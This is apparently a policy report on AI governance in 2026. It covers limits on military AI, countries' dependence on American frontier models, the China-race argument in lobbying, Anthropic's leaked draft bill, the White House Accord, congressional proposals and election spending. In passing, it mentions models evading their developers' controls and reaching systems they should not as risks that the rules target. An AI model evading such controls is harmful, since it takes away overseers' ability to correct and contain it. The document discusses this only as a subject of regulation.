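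The limit on autonomous weapons may not last, because Anthropic's stated reason for it was that Claude can't yet do the job reliably. That reason would no longer apply to a more reliable Claude. In the meantime, the military can use AI heavily without breaking the limit. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. That is an important safeguard, but a weak one if they approve a machine's suggestions every few seconds without time to think.

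Supporters of Amodei's entente strategy would answer that it is meant to help democratic armies. But the strategy also assumes that democracies will use the advantage better than autocracies would. The US government later would not promise, in a contract with Amodei's company, Anthropic, to avoid two uses of its AI that he considers dangerous to democracy. This doesn't make the United States as dangerous as an autocracy, since Anthropic could sue and partly win, but it does mean that a lead for democracies needs its own safeguards.

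### Why most countries can't train frontier models

Countries without a frontier developer have to decide how far to rely on someone else's. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, compare this to the choice countries faced over satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China each built or revived their own system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so despite being allied with the United States.

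A country would find it harder to copy a frontier developer than to copy GPS, because frontier AI models, unlike navigation systems, need replacing every few months. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs roughly 130–180 megawatts of power, compared with about 5 megawatts for Isambard-AI, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer. A country trying to do this would also need researchers whom the leading companies already pay very well.

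Waiting makes any given model cheaper to train, but it doesn't help a country catch up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. After two years, a country could match today's model with an eighth of the computing power. But the cost of training the newest models has been growing by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, so the leaders would by then be spending about six to twelve times as much as they do now. These trends are rough and may slow, but they would have to change a great deal before an ordinary national budget was enough to keep up.

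Even rich countries that try to build their own AI still depend on other countries. About 70% of the national projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it still had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. Europe will import its chips, and its industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry does.

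### What they can do instead

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper measures. The weaknesses in the last column are partly theirs and partly follow from the events of 2026:

| Measure | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements that guarantee access | Mostly diplomatic effort | The country that hosts the developer can break them |
| Domestic data centres that run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | They still need imported chips and somebody else's models |
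| Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Developers may stop publishing their best models |
| Staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Knowing what a model can do doesn't guarantee access to it |
| Computing centres shared by a region | More than one small country could afford | Members have to agree on who uses them |

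A guarantee of access would ideally include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies and some remedy if access is cut off. Countries with something to offer in return are in a stronger position. The United States has a reason to keep its promises to the Netherlands and Taiwan, for instance, because it depends on them for advanced chips. Kenya, which hopes to host data centres powered by geothermal energy, has much less to bargain with.

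Running models domestically protects a country against the sudden loss of a foreign service. It works best with open weights, which the country can store. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping a copy of the weights rather than relying on a website that hosts them, and testing regularly whether essential services can switch over. They also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, though a security official might reasonably refuse to use the Chinese supplier for sensitive work.

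Storing a copy of an open model has drawbacks too. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, so a stored copy is useless without a fairly large machine. The American government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, and China could restrict them too. Developers may also keep new models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen 4. Any of these changes could leave a country with a stored model that is a year old.

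Sharing facilities helps small countries most. European countries already run supercomputers jointly, and in 2026 the United Arab Emirates financed one in India that uses American chips. Such arrangements spread the cost but can't end the dependence on American suppliers.

The hedge also carries a safety risk. When Washington cuts off a closed model without notice, it gives its allies a reason to store open-weight ones, which are easier to misuse. Tighter American control over access could therefore make the most controllable models less attractive. Clear rules and guaranteed access for allied defenders would reduce this effect, and the United States would give up little by offering them unless it wanted to keep the option of threatening to cut allies off.

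One objection is that the June episode was an aberration, since the government backed down within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they know it works. They point to reports that other leading developers now let the government approve customers for their most advanced models. They admit that they are generalising from a single case. But the June episode did the government little harm, and the burden of the precautions they suggest is small compared with the losses from another withdrawal.

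### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain is a good test of how much influence a dependent country can have. It has strong researchers and respected security agencies but no frontier developer of its own, because Google's parent company owns DeepMind. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, and a group of British companies is training an open-weight national model. Woodward and Rogoyski think its remaining vulnerability is mainly diplomatic, since more computing capacity won't stop the US government from withdrawing access to a model.

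Britain is now trying to influence the rules instead. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

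Britain's AI Security Institute already tests American and Chinese models, so it could help verify what developers disclose. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the coalitions of democracies that Amodei and others propose. But a group that broad usually agrees on principles more easily than on inspections, and Burnham has indicated that he wants international principles before a British AI law. The United States has little reason to accept outside checks on its companies unless China does too.

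The compact's announced subjects also leave out the problem British users had in June. The compact could commit every government to human control of AI without limiting any government's power to cut off the others' access. Burnham could ask for notice and consultation before a country withdraws a model from its allies. That commitment would be easier to verify than most promises about AI, because the allies would notice at once if a country broke it.

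## How companies, campaigners and public opinion shape who gains influence

The American government can impose new rules for frontier AI on most of the leading developers, while Britain can only ask other countries to accept them. Companies and campaigners therefore put a lot of effort into persuading the American government. The argument that seems to have worked best is that the United States is in a race with China.

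### The race with China as a political argument

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how companies have used this argument since 2017, comparing what executives and officials said with the policies they wanted and the money they received. The article draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues.

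In 2017 China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, which alarmed American technology companies and defence officials. The next year Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

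Defence suppliers used the same fear to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, told Congress that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million deal in 2022, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed broad export controls the following year.

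In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly to keep pace with China, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Representative Erin Houchin gave the same reason for supporting a federal bill that would override state laws. She said America shouldn't "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

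People who agree that America must beat China can still want opposite policies. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, each recommended the policy that suited their own company. Amodei said that selling certain American chips to China was "mortgaging our future". Su accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in getting the world to use American technology.

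The argument seems to persuade politicians. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found "AI nationalism" to be one recurring theme in the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. Industry witnesses linked lightly regulated AI to American values, and several senators then took up the idea. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said policymakers who favour regulation change their position when he brings up China. He has an interest in sounding influential, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) does quote senators from both parties, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, saying that America should win against China.

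### Belief or self-interest

Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument that the real race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

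China clearly wants to be strong in AI. Its leader, Xi Jinping, said in 2018 that the country should occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies. But Chan told Congress in April 2026 that although DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about other goals, such as making models efficient. Chan's testimony weakens the claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence. Still, Chinese developers are only about four to eight months behind American ones, so they could build something dangerous soon after the Americans do, whether or not their government planned it.

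Many Americans who worry about China are probably sincere. Transformer agrees, citing an Axios report that Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in private. They would have had little reason to do that if the race were only a slogan to them. Lobbyists and think tanks may have convinced them, though. Transformer notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy funded two research organisations that influenced the administration, as well as fellows in government offices. It discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also its own main funder.

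A history like this can show who made an argument and what they gained, but not whether they believed it or what Congress would have done without it. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner published an essay urging America to win the AI race, then started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and is now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion. This is consistent both with believing the essay and with wanting to promote the fund.

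People's views are more informative when holding them costs money. Anthropic loses customers by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, although the chip controls it supports also hold back its competitors. Zuckerberg's warning looks more convenient, because two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government.

People's motives also don't determine whether the policy is good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the more practical objection that an exaggerated story about a race could come true, because China might start racing if it comes to believe that America already is.

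### Anthropic's draft bill

One argument for having a careful company in the lead is that leading developers get a say in Washington and can use it to ask for strong rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers is a good test of that argument. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October 2026.

The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the results and hire independent evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and notify it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

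According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if all of these conditions held:

1. The model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
2. The risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
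3. The Commerce Department asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and a judge agreed.

The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that the bill does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

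The word "imminent" could be a problem too. A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, far above the threshold of 50, but a judge might reasonably doubt that something is imminent when there is a 99% chance it won't happen.

Critics also objected to preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The bill would replace state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

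Under the proposal, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. He still called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House.

Hashim, who edits Transformer and is one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, agreed that it was weaker overall but said its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated research were better. It would also let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally, which matters a great deal if the main danger is AI that helps build its successor.

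Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement that thezvi reprints at length. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the company would rewrite the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut its models down. He defended the courts' role because a power to halt models could be abused, but accepted that the bar for using it mustn't be so high that nobody ever does. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

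After the June directive and the dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reasons to fear government abuse. Requiring the government to convince a judge would be a sensible protection. But the draft's protections against a reckless government also make it harder for a careful government to stop any developer, including one much less careful than Anthropic.

The draft bill might not have prevented the June episode. It would bar any other agency from suspending a model, but Cimino said it would leave export controls in place, and the June directive was an export control.

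Anthropic says it has supported preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The draft fell short of that, and the company promised changes only after the leak. Its influence in Washington did produce a proposal with real obligations, though not the strongest one available.

### The White House Accord

Trump didn't want a law at all. In mid-September he called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and suggested that no industry had ever asked for regulation that would bankrupt it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

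Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

| Layer | Who does the work | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams training and deploying a model | Its dangerous abilities, its alignment and whether it gets into systems it shouldn't |
| Internal review | A separate team in the company | Whether the controls work and staff fix the problems they find |
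| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Reports from all of the above |

The Accord is two pages long and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

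Audits are the most useful part of the Accord, but it lets each company choose its own auditor. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead CAISI, told the Associated Press that the companies wanted to set the terms of the audits and pick the evaluators, and weren't asking for more oversight from the agency equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for Transluce, which companies could pick as an evaluator, so he was arguing against his employer's commercial interest.

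The government could run the assessments itself. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal rules, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. But CAISI would need many more staff, and the disputes over Anthropic show why a company might not want this government as its only assessor.

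The fourth layer depends on who controls the board. A committee of directors can restrain a hired chief executive, but this will be harder at a company like SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds so much of the power.

The Accord may still have some effect. A White House group called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies that depend on the government for licences and contracts will presumably try to meet that deadline, even though it may be voluntary.

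### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals for binding rules. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
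|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
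| Other powers | | | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions |

The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal that addresses AI research done by AI. It would let the regulator require a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set bounds and to keep people meaningfully involved, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It is also the only proposal with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, Anthropic's models might improve as much as they would have in three years at the pace before October 2025.

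The FRONTIER Act shows how quickly the politics changed. It grew out of a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its limits on state regulation would make it do more harm than good. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep more protective laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Obernolte has not joined the revised bill.

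### Who would pay for the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulators that they serve it instead of the public. In AI, people use the term to accuse big companies either of weakening the rules or of wanting demanding rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them.

There is more evidence for the first accusation. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, looked for signs of capture in the AI industry and found 249 cases. The most common kinds were evading or disputing existing laws and spreading the idea that regulation stifles innovation, according to Irish Tech News' *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*. The count doesn't measure how often these tactics worked. It also depends on what the researchers regard as capture, since a company may sincerely believe a rule stifles innovation and may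 even be right.

Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, made the second accusation, telling the Associated Press that the top companies were building "a wall or a moat" with safety as the reason. The proposed rules only partly support this, because many exempt small companies. The June draft's main duties applied to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would cover.

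The table shows who would probably bear the cost of some of the main ideas. No rule in it has taken effect, so the last two columns are partly guesswork:

| Rule | Who would bear most of the cost | Who might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Audits only for developers with high revenue | The largest American developers | Smaller developers |
| Approval before release | Companies that can't afford delays, and developers that publish weights | Large companies with staff to handle applications |
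| Liability for a model's unintended actions | Developers of widely used agents, and of open models that they can't repair | Developers that can monitor and correct their models |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | The fastest-improving developers | Slower ones, if the limits let them catch up |
| A ban on Chinese open-weight models on government devices | Chinese developers | American developers |
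| A ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on | Google and Amazon | Developers that rent their computing power |

The last two ideas come from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Pramila Jayapal. Gottheimer's bill, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on Chinese open models. It is the most explicit attempt here to favour one country's developers.

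Jayapal's plan is hardest on large companies. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and reapprove it every ten years. Smaller companies would also need charters, from a new federal authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A startup might find it harder to get a charter than Google would.

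Even among companies above a revenue threshold, fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from smaller ones. If an audit cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only about 0.02% for Anthropic at its 2026 rate. Rules like these could therefore exempt the smallest companies and still give the largest an advantage over mid-sized ones.

Revenue is also a poor measure of danger. A developer that publishes a model's weights may earn little from it, even if millions of people use it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, would cover a system only if it cost over $100 million to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, this excludes any brand-new model, however dangerous, because it earned nothing the year before. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing,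 so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that its sponsors wrote it to address.

Whether a rule helps the leaders therefore depends more on details like these than on whether the leaders support it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told the Associated Press of his suspicion that the companies' talk of caution was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political pressure. If he is right, we would expect them to welcome the Accord, which requires little of them, and to resist limits on growth. They did sign the Accord, but Amodei has also asked for speed limits in law, which doesn't fit Kokotajlo's theory very well. Anthropic's position on the SAFE AI Act should be better evidence of how serious Amodei is about that request than another essay would be.

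### Election money

American AI companies and their investors have funded both sides of this argument. Much of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give directly to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC, has raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It supports candidates who want a single national approach to AI, and its spokesman talks about winning the race against China. Its advertisements often don't mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

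On the other side, Public First Action supports candidates who want more government oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports from federal filings that the group has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. This condition is weaker than it seems, because funding a group's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on elections.

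The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which each party chooses its candidates. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York. Bores lost, which must have frightened some politicians, but he said afterwards that the spending had helped draw attention to AI.

The networks then became much more cautious. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, although it had $34 million available, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Meta put $65 million into political groups, then took back $25 million. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI.

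Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But Democrats won majorities in both houses, and many Republicans with no connection to AI also lost, so Public First oversimplified when it called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

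The two sides spending this money disagree more about how strict federal rules should be than about whether to have any. Leading the Future backed Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Leading the Future wanted federal rules that would replace state ones, and Anthropic's leaked draft would also have replaced some state rules.

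### What the public wants

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Pew Research Center found that 58% were concerned that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

AI also seems to have affected how people voted. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll grouped AI and data centres together, so people worried about their electricity bills and people worried about human extinction would both have said yes, even though they might want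 very different laws.

These results give little support for favoring a particular developer. A person who thinks the government has done too little might trust Anthropic more than OpenAI, or trust neither, and might fear a Chinese lead or consider the race an excuse. If anything, the desire for more regulation suggests that people would like to limit every developer. A poll that Transformer published in December similarly found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

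The new Congress will have more reason to act on this, but Democrats can't pass a law alone if Trump opposes it. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House. Maloy is the only Republican so far to have put her name to any of the three proposals.
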